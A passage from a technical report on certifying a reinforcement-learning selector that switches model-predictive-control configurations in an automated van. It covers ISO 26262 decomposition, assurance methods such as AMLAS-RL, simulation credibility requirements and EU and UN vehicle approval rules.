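| Wrong but valid index | Memory fault, or a situation that training did not cover | A configuration takes over in a state it may not handle | Proof that every sequence is safe, or a check of the car's state |
| Rapid alternation | Timer fault | Errors may grow although each configuration is sound | Enforced minimum hold |
| Stuck index | Crashed process | The car drives with constant weights, perhaps poorly | Timeout and a default configuration |
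| Late output | Overloaded processor | The configuration suits a stretch of road already behind the car | Rejection of late outputs |
| Invalid index, such as 26 | Corrupted message | The software may read unrelated memory as weights | Range check |

The invalid index is the easiest to deal with. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) lists the error-detection methods in ISO 26262, including range checks, plausibility checks and external monitoring, and finds that range checks work as well for learned components as for programmed ones. But a range check accepts every number from 0 to 25, even a badly chosen one. Running the network on two processors and comparing the outputs would reveal a memory fault but not a bad choice that the network has learned, because both copies would produce it.

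A late output can also shorten the next hold. If one index arrives 0.4 seconds late and the next arrives on time, the first configuration is active for only 1.2 seconds. In the double-integrator example, the dwell-time argument requires at least 1.25 seconds for the slower controller. The software should therefore measure the hold from the moment a configuration takes effect, regardless of the selector's schedule.

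A stuck index is probably the mildest failure, because the offline search tested constant weights. But changing to a default configuration after a timeout is itself a switch, so it has to be safe too.

### Why a low rating depends on every sequence

*An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) explains that a safety goal takes the level of the hazard it addresses, and every requirement derived from that goal takes the same level. If the goal is that the motion controller must not take the van out of its lane, and the hazard is rated ASIL D, the selector also starts at ASIL D. Developing a neural network to that level would be very difficult, since nobody can tell from its parameters what it will do in each situation. The designer would prefer to rate the selector QM and assign ASIL D to the controller beneath it.

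ISO 26262 permits something like this through a method called decomposition. Engineers may divide a safety requirement between sufficiently independent elements and lower the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) of some of them. ASIL D can become B and B, C and A, or D and QM. But each element must satisfy the original requirement by itself. *Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems* (2026) describes the usual case, in which redundant and diverse subsystems deliver signals for the same purpose, so that one can compensate if the other fails.

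The selector and the MPC are not redundant in this way. The selector can't steer the car if the MPC fails, and the MPC uses whatever weights the selector has chosen. The split into D and QM is therefore valid only if the MPC keeps the van in its lane however badly the selector behaves. Written out, the requirement on the MPC is

x(0) ∈ X₀ ⇒ x(t) ∈ S for all t ≥ 0 and for every sequence σ

where x is the state of the car, X₀ the set of permitted starting states and S the set of states in which the van is inside its lane. σ stands for any sequence of valid indices, each held for at least 1.6 seconds. This is the inheritance claim, which the offline search, with its constant weights, doesn't establish.

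Engineers who put elements of different levels on the same computer also have to show freedom from interference, which means that a failure in the QM element cannot make the ASIL D element violate its safety requirement. The selector's network must not overwrite the catalogue in memory or use so much processor time that the MPC misses one of its deadlines, which come every 0.02 seconds. Memory protection and fixed time budgets can prevent both. They cannot prevent a failed selector from interfering with the MPC by sending valid indices on schedule in a harmful order, if such an order exists.

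So the designer can't cite the low rating as evidence for the inheritance claim, because the rating depends on that claim being true. The claim becomes a safety requirement at ASIL D and needs its own evidence. Without that evidence, the designer can develop the selector to ASIL D or add a high-integrity monitor that blocks dangerous choices.

A QM rating also doesn't settle whether ISO 21448 applies. For example, Abbaspour and colleagues rated the unintended activation of a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways S2, E2 and C2, which gives QM. But if the perception software mistakes a nearby road for the motorway, it may offer the feature on a road the car can't handle. ISO 21448 then requires an assessment of the remaining risk, given the same severity and controllability ratings. A valid inheritance claim would settle the question of remaining risk for lane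 keeping, but not for a selector whose choices made the van brake so abruptly that the car behind ran into it.

### What would need verifying at the high level

The catalogue contains 182 numbers, in 26 sets of seven, so a checksum can detect corruption and a person can compare the numbers with the test records. The simulator and optimisation software that produced the catalogue are harder to trust, because an error in either could introduce a bad configuration unnoticed. Part 8 of ISO 26262 covers confidence in software tools for this reason, and the manufacturer would have to show how it would detect such an error.

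The switching logic is a small program, but it must replace all seven parameters at once. If the MPC begins a calculation when only some of them have changed, it uses a configuration that is not in the catalogue. A switch between two entries that differ in every parameter could produce any of 126 such mixtures. The logic must also reject invalid indices and enforce the hold with a clock that the selector cannot alter.

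The solver is a much larger program, and its output can change with every input. A designer could verify each plan instead of the solver. A plan has 38 steps, so a simple program could recalculate them with the car model and check each one against the limits much faster than the solver can find the plan. The solver could then have a lower rating if the checking program and the controller that takes over after a rejected plan have the higher one. If the designer uses a runtime monitor for the selector's choices, the monitor and its fallback also need the higher rating.

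This list doesn't include the network's parameters, the reward or the training algorithm, so if the inheritance claim is valid, the manufacturer could retrain the selector without repeating the high-level work. Changing the catalogue would still take a lot of work. Replacing one of the 26 configurations affects 50 of the 650 possible switches, and the manufacturer would need to renew the evidence for each of those 50.

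### The top of a safety case

The top claim could be that the motion controller never takes the van out of its lane within stated conditions, whatever the selector chooses. The four premises of the inheritance argument would then become subclaims.

| Subclaim | Evidence needed | Evidence in the 2024 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Each configuration, used alone, keeps the van within a stated distance of its line from every permitted starting state | Runs of every stored entry with varied offsets, speeds and grip | Search runs, possibly without the cluster centres, and no published lateral limit |
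| Any sequence of configurations, each held for at least 1.6 seconds, does the same | A proof with known constants or a runtime check, and a search for harmful sequences | One published run with an untrained selector |
| The real van strays from the simulated one by no more than a stated amount | Measurements on the van, loaded and empty, on wet and dry roads | None |
| The tests cover the conditions in which the van may drive | A list of permitted conditions and a record of those tested | Three racetracks |

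The numerical limits in the subclaims must be consistent with each other. A van two metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 75 centimetres to spare on each side. If the real van may stray 40 centimetres further from its line than the simulated one, the first two subclaims must hold in simulation with a limit of 35 centimetres, or less if the position estimate can be wrong. The target in the Munich search was apparently a maximum deviation below about half a metre, which would not be strict enough.

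For the subclaim about the model, the manufacturer would need to compare each safety-relevant quantity separately between the simulator and the real car. Chandra Shekar and colleagues tested a learned J-turn, in which a car reverses, spins through 180 degrees and drives on, in a simulator and on a real Mini Cooper. Heading change, sideslip and yaw rate relative to speed matched, but the measures of force and roll did not. The Munich search has one condition on position and another on acceleration, so a simulator might be accurate enough to check the first but not the second.

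The same work shows how much can depend on the choice of test conditions. The J-turn policy had a reported success rate of 90.11 per cent on dry asphalt from one initial state. The team then ran 1,152 simulated trials, varying the weather, the lighting, the length of the run, the wait before the manoeuvre and the thresholds at which the car moves from one phase to the next. Only 215 trials (18.7 per cent) came within 10 degrees of a full reversal. In 195 of those (16.9 per cent of all trials), the car had also almost stopped rotating and sliding in the last half second, as the team required for an acceptable trial.

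However, the fall from 90 to 17 per cent exaggerates the effect of the road. Many of the trials changed the phase thresholds, which are part of the policy's own schedule, so they tested an altered policy. The figure therefore does not estimate how often the original policy would fail in rain.

The second criterion would suit the selector because it concerns the car's state when one controller takes over from another. It was also not part of the training objective. The Munich selector's reward measures only tracking errors, so a test equally independent of its training objective would count constraint violations and record sideslip and yaw rate at every switch.

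### Assurance methods for reinforcement learning

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) describes a six-stage method for building a safety case for a learned component. The stages cover, in order, the safety requirements of the whole system, the requirements for the component, data, learning, verification and deployment. Engineers return to an earlier stage when a later one reveals a problem.

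AMLAS was written for supervised learning, in which engineers can inspect a fixed dataset, but a reinforcement-learning policy generates its own data as it acts. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaces the datasets with plans for training, internal testing and verification. A separate team writes the verification plan, and the developers don't see it while they build the system. The simulator has to reproduce the real dynamics, cover the operating environment and supply inputs like those of the deployed system. Training has to explore widely and revisit states where appropriate.

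Their worked example is a simulated delivery vehicle that must reach its goal in at least 60 per cent of missions, collide in at most 10 per cent and spend no more than 20 time steps in risky zones. In 1,000 internal trials, the trained policy reached the goal in 60.2 per cent, collided in 7.56 per cent and spent an average of 15.94 steps in the zones. The verification team's 500 random trials gave similar results. When the team ran 250 more trials with the vehicle starting close to an obstacle, the success rate fell to 57.6 per cent and the average time in the zones rose to 23.48 steps. Imrie and colleagues count this as a failure and advise returning to the planning stage.

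The targeted trials revealed a weakness that random ones had missed. A targeted test of the Munich selector could similarly start halfway through a bend with a large error. The pass marks in the example are less convincing. With 1,000 trials, a result of 60.2 per cent is compatible with a true rate between about 57 and 63 per cent, so it doesn't show that the true rate reaches the required 60. Many missions could also take more than 20 steps even if the average is 15.94.

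AMLAS-RL, a method from Imrie and colleagues, produces evidence about one trained network. An untrained selector would fail the method's requirements for good driving and never be deployed, and a retrained selector would need new verification. If the inheritance claim cannot be proved for a given catalogue, AMLAS-RL is a reasonable way to collect evidence about the selector the manufacturer wants to sell.

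Other researchers have tried to fill gaps in such methods. Dearstyne, Alarcon Granadeno and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Safety and Trustworthiness in Cyber-Physical Systems*, propose a framework and demonstrate it on three small-drone applications. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) criticises AMLAS for concentrating on the period before deployment. This criticism matters for a van whose tyres and load change in service.

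### Whether the burden only moves

*Taming Silent Failures* (2025) gives an optimistic view of certification. It presents a runtime monitor as a safety mechanism under ISO 26262 that engineers can verify even when they can't verify the AI it monitors. Decomposition applies the same reasoning to the selector, with the MPC and its switching logic in place of the monitor.

The objection is that this only moves the burden to unproven assumptions. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), ISO/PAS 8800 presupposes that someone has converted the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component, which has not been done for Level 3 systems. AMLAS likewise assumes that the system requirements it starts from are correct.

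Abbaspour and colleagues give one undesired event per million kilometres as an example of a target. This is difficult to convert into a limit on the selector's harmful choices. At 100 kilometres per hour, the selector makes about 22.5 million choices over that distance. Even if it could use up the whole allowance, at most one choice in 22.5 million could cause such an event, and whether a choice would cause one depends on the state of the car at the time. A proof that every sequence of choices is safe would remove the need for such a rate, because it would rule out harmful choices wherever its assumptions hold.

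For the 2024 controller, the objection is justified, because a QM rating would make the safety argument depend on a claim about switching, rather than on the network, and that claim has very little evidence behind it. Still, the switching claim is easier to investigate than the network because it concerns 26 fixed configurations and a van that engineers can measure. Overshoot and decay constants for those configurations, with an allowance for the difference between the simulated and real vans, would give an assessor something definite to check.

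## How vehicle approval accepts simulation evidence

The last premise of the inheritance argument is that the tested conditions represent the road. Manufacturers design an automated driving system for a set of conditions that regulators call its operational design domain (ODD). These can include the type of road, speed, weather and time of day. Simulated runs can count as evidence about the ODD only if the manufacturer shows that the simulator is accurate enough and that the runs cover the ODD.

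### Who decides

European countries, Japan and many others use type approval. Under a 1958 UN agreement, a national authority checks a vehicle type against UN regulations, and the other countries that apply those regulations recognise its approval. National authorities in the EU also apply EU regulations in the same way. A test organisation appointed by the authority, called a technical service, usually carries out the tests.

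In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the federal safety standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration doesn't approve designs before sale, but it can investigate defects and order recalls. The manufacturer therefore decides how much weight to give its simulations, and a regulator or court may question that decision after something goes wrong.

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adds an authorisation for vehicles that can drive themselves safely and legally. The Secretary of State may grant it, and a company must take responsibility for how the vehicle drives. The safety principles behind this decision must aim for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The government has planned to have the full scheme running in the second half of 2027.

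EU law also compares the system with human drivers. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) defines an unreasonable risk as one that is higher overall than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. The manufacturer has to show that its system doesn't increase the risk overall or in any safety-relevant scenario. The 2024 study compared its untrained selector with a controller whose cost weights a human expert had tuned, so its results don't show whether the selector would crash more often than human drivers.

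### Which rules the van would meet

An authority approves a whole driving function, and the motion controller is only one part of it. The same selector would fall under different rules depending on whether the driver or the system has to watch the road.

If the driver has to watch the Munich controller, two UN regulations could apply. Regulation 79 covers steering equipment, including some functions that keep a car in its lane. The UN Economic Commission for Europe's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers systems that assist with both steering and speed for a sustained period, as the Munich controller would. The driver remains responsible and must be able to intervene at any time. In the EU, this regulation applies only to vehicles that have such a system, and a later amendment published on EUR-Lex brings these systems into the approval of vehicles built in unlimited numbers.

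Driver supervision makes approval easier, but it protects poorly against fast failures. In the double-integrator example, a badly timed switch takes the car from one metre on one side of its line to 1.68 metres on the other in about 1.4 seconds, a time in which even an attentive driver could do little.

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, in which the driver may stop watching the road but must take over when prompted. For vehicles that need no driver, the 2022 EU regulation covers passenger or goods transport in a predefined area, trips on a predefined route and automated valet parking. Manufacturers have had to use a small-series scheme for such vehicles, with at most 1,500 registrations per type per year. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) added detailed requirements for valet parking so that the limit could be lifted for that use first. Valet parking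 is therefore the quickest route to large numbers of vehicles, but it is also the use least like the Munich tests because parking systems may drive at no more than 30 kilometres per hour.

The UN's vehicle forum adopted a more general regulation for automated driving systems in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The United Nations (2026) notified member countries on 30 July, giving them six months to object. The regulation will enter into force at the end of that period unless more than a fifth of them object.

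| Rule | Function it covers | Who watches the road | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 79 | Steering, including some lane keeping | Driver | In force |
| UN Regulation 171 | Sustained help with steering and speed | Driver | In force since September 2024 |
| UN Regulation 157 | Automated lane keeping | System, until it asks the driver to take over | In force since 2021 |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Driverless transport in set areas or on set routes, and valet parking | System | In force, amended in March 2026 |
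| UN Regulation 185 | Automated driving in general | System | Not in force before the end of January 2027 |

A parallel UN Global Technical Regulation is meant for countries with other legal systems, including the United States, which can write it into their own law. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's account, describes a draft with few explicit performance figures. Manufacturers would instead have to run an audited safety management system and use simulation tools whose limitations they understand.

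### What the simulation file has to contain

The 2022 EU regulation has the most detailed rules on simulation evidence, and the 2026 amendment left them unchanged. They require a credibility assessment, which establishes what a simulator can be trusted to show. The manufacturer records the assessment in a simulation handbook. Regulation 171, which covers driver assistance, has an annex on the same subject.

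The handbook has to describe the complete set of simulation tools, the purpose of each test, and the assumptions behind the models. For the Munich van, the manufacturer would have to explain why a model that merges the two wheels of each axle is adequate for the intended roads. The regulation gives no figure for an acceptable difference between simulation and reality, and the manufacturer would also have to justify its own.

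The authority examines a tool more thoroughly the more serious an error in it could be and the more strongly its results influence the driving system. A simulator that only illustrates the car's behaviour might need no assessment. The Munich simulator was used to choose the catalogue's entries and train the selector, so an error in it could change how the van drives, and it would be a clear candidate for the full assessment.

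The manufacturer must store every simulator version that produced approval evidence and be able to trace each result to its version. If a simulation uses random numbers, the manufacturer must also describe how much the results vary and be able to repeat any run exactly. An assessor could then rerun the untrained selector's lap with the same initial network, or ask for laps with a thousand other initial networks.

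The manufacturer also has to document why it trusts the teams that validate and use the simulator, for example through training records. The authority is not allowed to replace the manufacturer's judgement of their expertise with its own, but it can still test the simulator itself.

In the data section, the manufacturer has to show where the measurements behind the model came from, how good they are, which functions they cover and how it used them to set the model's parameters. For the van, the measurements would include steering and braking tests with different loads and tyres. The manufacturer should leave some of the test drives out when setting the parameters, because a model usually matches the data used to fit it better than new data.

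#### Checking the software and the model

The regulation distinguishes between checking whether the software solves its equations correctly (verification) and checking whether those equations describe the real car well enough (validation).

In verification, the manufacturer first checks the code for errors and for combinations of inputs that make the simulation unstable or unrealistic, then estimates the numerical error. The Munich simulation advances in steps of 0.02 seconds, so an engineer could repeat a run with steps of 0.01 seconds and compare the largest lateral deviation. If it changed by a centimetre, the step length would hardly matter, but a change of ten centimetres would mean the earlier result was too inaccurate for a lane that leaves 75 centimetres on each side.

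The manufacturer next runs a sensitivity analysis, changing the inputs and parameters slightly and recording which affect the result most. The most influential parameters then need the most careful measurement. The Monza comparison suggests that tyre grip would be among them when the car is close to the limit.

To validate a simulator, the manufacturer chooses measures such as position, speed and acceleration over time, sets a threshold for how closely the simulation must match reality, and shows that the simulator meets it. The manufacturer can validate the tyre or steering model separately, the whole vehicle model, the sensor models, or everything together. The scenarios must cover as much as possible of the domain for which the manufacturer will use the simulator as evidence.

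One requirement is that the validation scenarios be sufficient for the simulator to perform the same way outside them, which no finite set of comparisons can guarantee. A van that matches its model in fifty dry bends may still differ from it on wet leaves. The same text also has a more workable requirement, that the assessment define an envelope within which the simulator may support an approval. For the van, the envelope might be dry or wet asphalt, up to a stated speed and sideways acceleration.

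#### Turning uncertainty into a margin

The last part of the assessment estimates how wrong the simulated results could be. The manufacturer must consider uncertainty in the model's inputs, parameters and structure, and follow its effects through the whole simulation. If the results are uncertain enough to need a safety margin, the manufacturer must then leave one.

Suppose that, for the largest lateral deviation in a bend, uncertain grip adds a standard deviation of 5 centimetres, uncertain load 8 and the position estimate 10. If these errors are independent, their combined standard deviation is

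√(5² + 8² + 10²) ≈ 13.7 centimetres

Two standard deviations give a margin of about 27 centimetres.

A structural error doesn't combine this way. If a single-track model regularly underestimates the deviation by 30 centimetres, the manufacturer has to correct the model or add the whole 30 centimetres. Adding it brings the total margin to about 57 centimetres. In a lane with 75 centimetres free on each side, a simulated run would then pass only if the van stayed within about 18 centimetres of its line.

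The regulation also calls for the manufacturer to separate variation that testing can estimate but not remove, such as gusts, from uncertainty that testing could reduce, such as an unmeasured tyre parameter. This distinction shows where a day of testing would help most. Weighing the van, for example, would probably reduce the 8 centimetres.

GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, reports on a UN workshop about virtual tests as an optional alternative to physical ones. The participants had not yet agreed on the levels of credibility, how to treat uncertainty and safety margins, or what qualifications authorities and technical services need.

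### How the other evidence shares the work

The authority assesses the handbook and may test the complete simulation tool against physical trials. Even if the authority accepts the tool, the European Commission doesn't allow simulation to replace the physical tests listed in the regulation. Simulation is mainly for scenarios that are difficult to stage on a track or in traffic.

One of the listed physical tests checks that the vehicle stays in its lane and moves stably at different speeds and in different curves. The test must last at least five minutes and include a lead vehicle that swerves and another vehicle close beside. In five minutes, the Munich selector would make about 188 choices, so a test of that length could include at most 29 per cent of the 650 possible switches. A pass would be valuable evidence about the real van, but weak evidence about every possible sequence of switches.

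Another test requires the vehicle to avoid hitting a lead vehicle that brakes to a standstill at 6 metres per second squared or more. The Munich van's interface limits braking to 3.5 metres per second squared at speeds above 11 metres per second. If both vehicles are travelling at 30 metres per second, the lead vehicle stops within 75 metres, while the van needs 111 metres just to slow to 11 metres per second. The planner would have to leave a gap of well over 36 metres, or a separate emergency brake would have to intervene, because no choice of cost weights could make up for too short a gap.

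The authority also has to check the driving system with a fault in an individual unit, by feeding in the signals that such a fault would produce. This is simple for the selector, because the technical service could disconnect the network and send its own indices: a constant index, a random series, or the worst sequence that a computer search has found. The van would have to stay in its lane each time. This physical test would come closest to testing the inheritance claim, and it could start at low speed on an empty track.

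Road tests show how the complete system behaves among real road users, including whether it follows traffic rules. They rarely include dangerous events, because the authority can't arrange a near-collision in public traffic. The audit covers what tests can't show, such as how the manufacturer manages design changes, suppliers and known failures. The manufacturer's safety management system needs a certificate, which is valid for at most three years.

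After approval, the manufacturer must report critical occurrences, such as a collision with an injury, without delay, and has a month to report certain other problems that it needs to remedy. Each year it must also show that the vehicles perform consistently with their pre-sale assessment. If 1,500 vans each drove 50,000 kilometres in a year without a critical occurrence, the true rate could still be as high as one per 25 million kilometres, at 95 per cent confidence. No manufacturer could drive those 75 million kilometres on a test track, but evidence from vehicles in service comes only after passengers have been exposed to the risk.

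The regulation's list of events to record includes collisions, emergency manoeuvres and lane changes, together with the software version. It doesn't include changes to controller settings, so after a crash an investigator might not know which configuration was active. Logging the index of each choice would take less than 1.5 kilobytes per hour of driving, since one choice every 1.6 seconds produces 2,250 indices an hour.

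The coming UN regulation relies more on the safety management system, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). An explanatory text that the European Commission proposed in April 2026 would allow virtual tests to confirm the manufacturer's claims, within the scope and capability of the simulator (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026). GlobalAutoRegs reports that UN experts were still revising the guidance document in September. Simulation may therefore count for more under the new rules, which would make the credibility assessment more important.

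### What the 2024 results could contribute

Some material from the 2024 study could go into an approval file. The manufacturer has to explain how it arrived at the system's logic, and Zarrouki and colleagues publish the search method, the reward, the training settings and much of the timing. The file must also list every input, its range and its effect on the system's behaviour. The selector has few enough inputs to list, but describing how each one affects the neural network's choice would take further analysis.

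The untrained Monteblanco run could serve as a fault test, a use its designers don't mention. It simulates roughly what would happen if a software fault loaded random or outdated parameters into the network. But it is only one test, and the approval file would need many more, with stated pass marks.

The tracking results on Monteblanco and Las Vegas show that the design works in principle. They couldn't support a claim about safety on the road, because the paper doesn't validate the simulator against the van, define an operating domain, vary the grip or include other road users.

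Few passengers would tolerate the speeds and accelerations of a racing line. If the van carried standing or unbelted passengers, the EU regulation would normally limit its combined horizontal acceleration to 2.4 metres per second squared. It could then take a bend with a 60-metre radius at no more than 12 metres per second, instead of 18.8. The settings that track a racing line best may not be the best for such gentle driving, or even suitable for it.

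The software also calculates the racing line beforehand and nothing blocks it, so the selector's preview of the next 3.04 seconds is always correct. On a road, another car may cut in just after the selector has chosen a configuration. The planner would send a new trajectory, and the MPC would start to follow it within 0.02 seconds, but it could keep using the old weights for up to 1.6 seconds. Every configuration, including those meant for straights, would therefore have to handle an emergency manoeuvre, whether it is active at the start or takes over partway through.

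The EU regulation names rain, snow, light, fog, road markings and road category among the conditions that an automated system must recognise. Light and fog affect the cameras more than the motion controller. For the controller, a useful list would be grip, load, slope, crosswind, speed, curvature and error in the estimated position. Taking a low, medium and high value for each gives 2,187 combinations. The three racetracks vary speed and curvature, but the paper mentions no variation in the other five factors.

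A standard experimental design can include every pair of values of any two factors in only 18 of the 2,187 combinations. Running each of the 26 configurations alone for 110 seconds in each of those 18 would take about 14 hours of simulated driving. These runs would reveal, for example, a configuration that fails whenever low grip coincides with a heavy load. They could miss a failure that needs three particular values together, and they wouldn't test switching. But they would cover far more of a road domain than further laps on dry racetracks.

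### A selector that keeps learning

An approval applies to a particular version of the software. UN Regulation 156 requires manufacturers to have a certified system for managing software updates. Before each update, the manufacturer must determine whether it affects an approved function, and if it does, the approval may need an extension. An identification number on the vehicle or in the manufacturer's records links the installed software to its approval. Under the 2022 EU regulation, the software's identification must change whenever an update alters a function the regulation covers.

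A selector that learned while driving would be hard to approve under this system. In the 2024 training, the network changed after every 512 choices in each simulation. A van on the same schedule would have a new network after less than 14 minutes of driving, or about 35 in an eight-hour day. If 1,500 vans each learned separately, they would produce more than 50,000 networks a day, too many for any authority to assess individually.

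The manufacturer might argue that these changes don't affect the approved function because every selector is safe. It would then have to prove the inheritance claim for the real van within its operating domain. Even then, the authority could object that it had also approved how the van follows other vehicles and controls its speed, and that a new network may do either worse.

In the 2024 paper, the further training on Las Vegas slightly improved lateral tracking but worsened speed tracking. If the approval had included a limit on speed error, the manufacturer would have had to check whether the new network still met it.

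The paper doesn't report how the updated selector performed on Monteblanco and Modena, where it had first trained. Neural networks can lose earlier skills when they train only on new data. If the simulated laps at Las Vegas Motor Speedway followed its well-known oval, all the bends turned the same way. A van that trained for a month on one motorway could similarly get worse at driving in towns, so the manufacturer would have to repeat the old tests after every update as well as testing the van on the new road.

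A more practical arrangement would keep the network fixed in each van. The vans would send recorded data to the manufacturer, which would train a new selector in the simulator, repeat all the tests and release one numbered version for every van. With four releases a year, the authority could examine each one. The vans would adapt more slowly, but the annual safety report would cover thousands of vehicles that all run the same software.

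The 2022 regulation doesn't forbid learning after approval. If a system uses continuous-learning algorithms, the manufacturer must document the data processing, but the regulation sets no separate test for these algorithms. UN experts are preparing a reference document on AI in vehicles, which GlobalAutoRegs lists for submission to the forum's June 2027 session.
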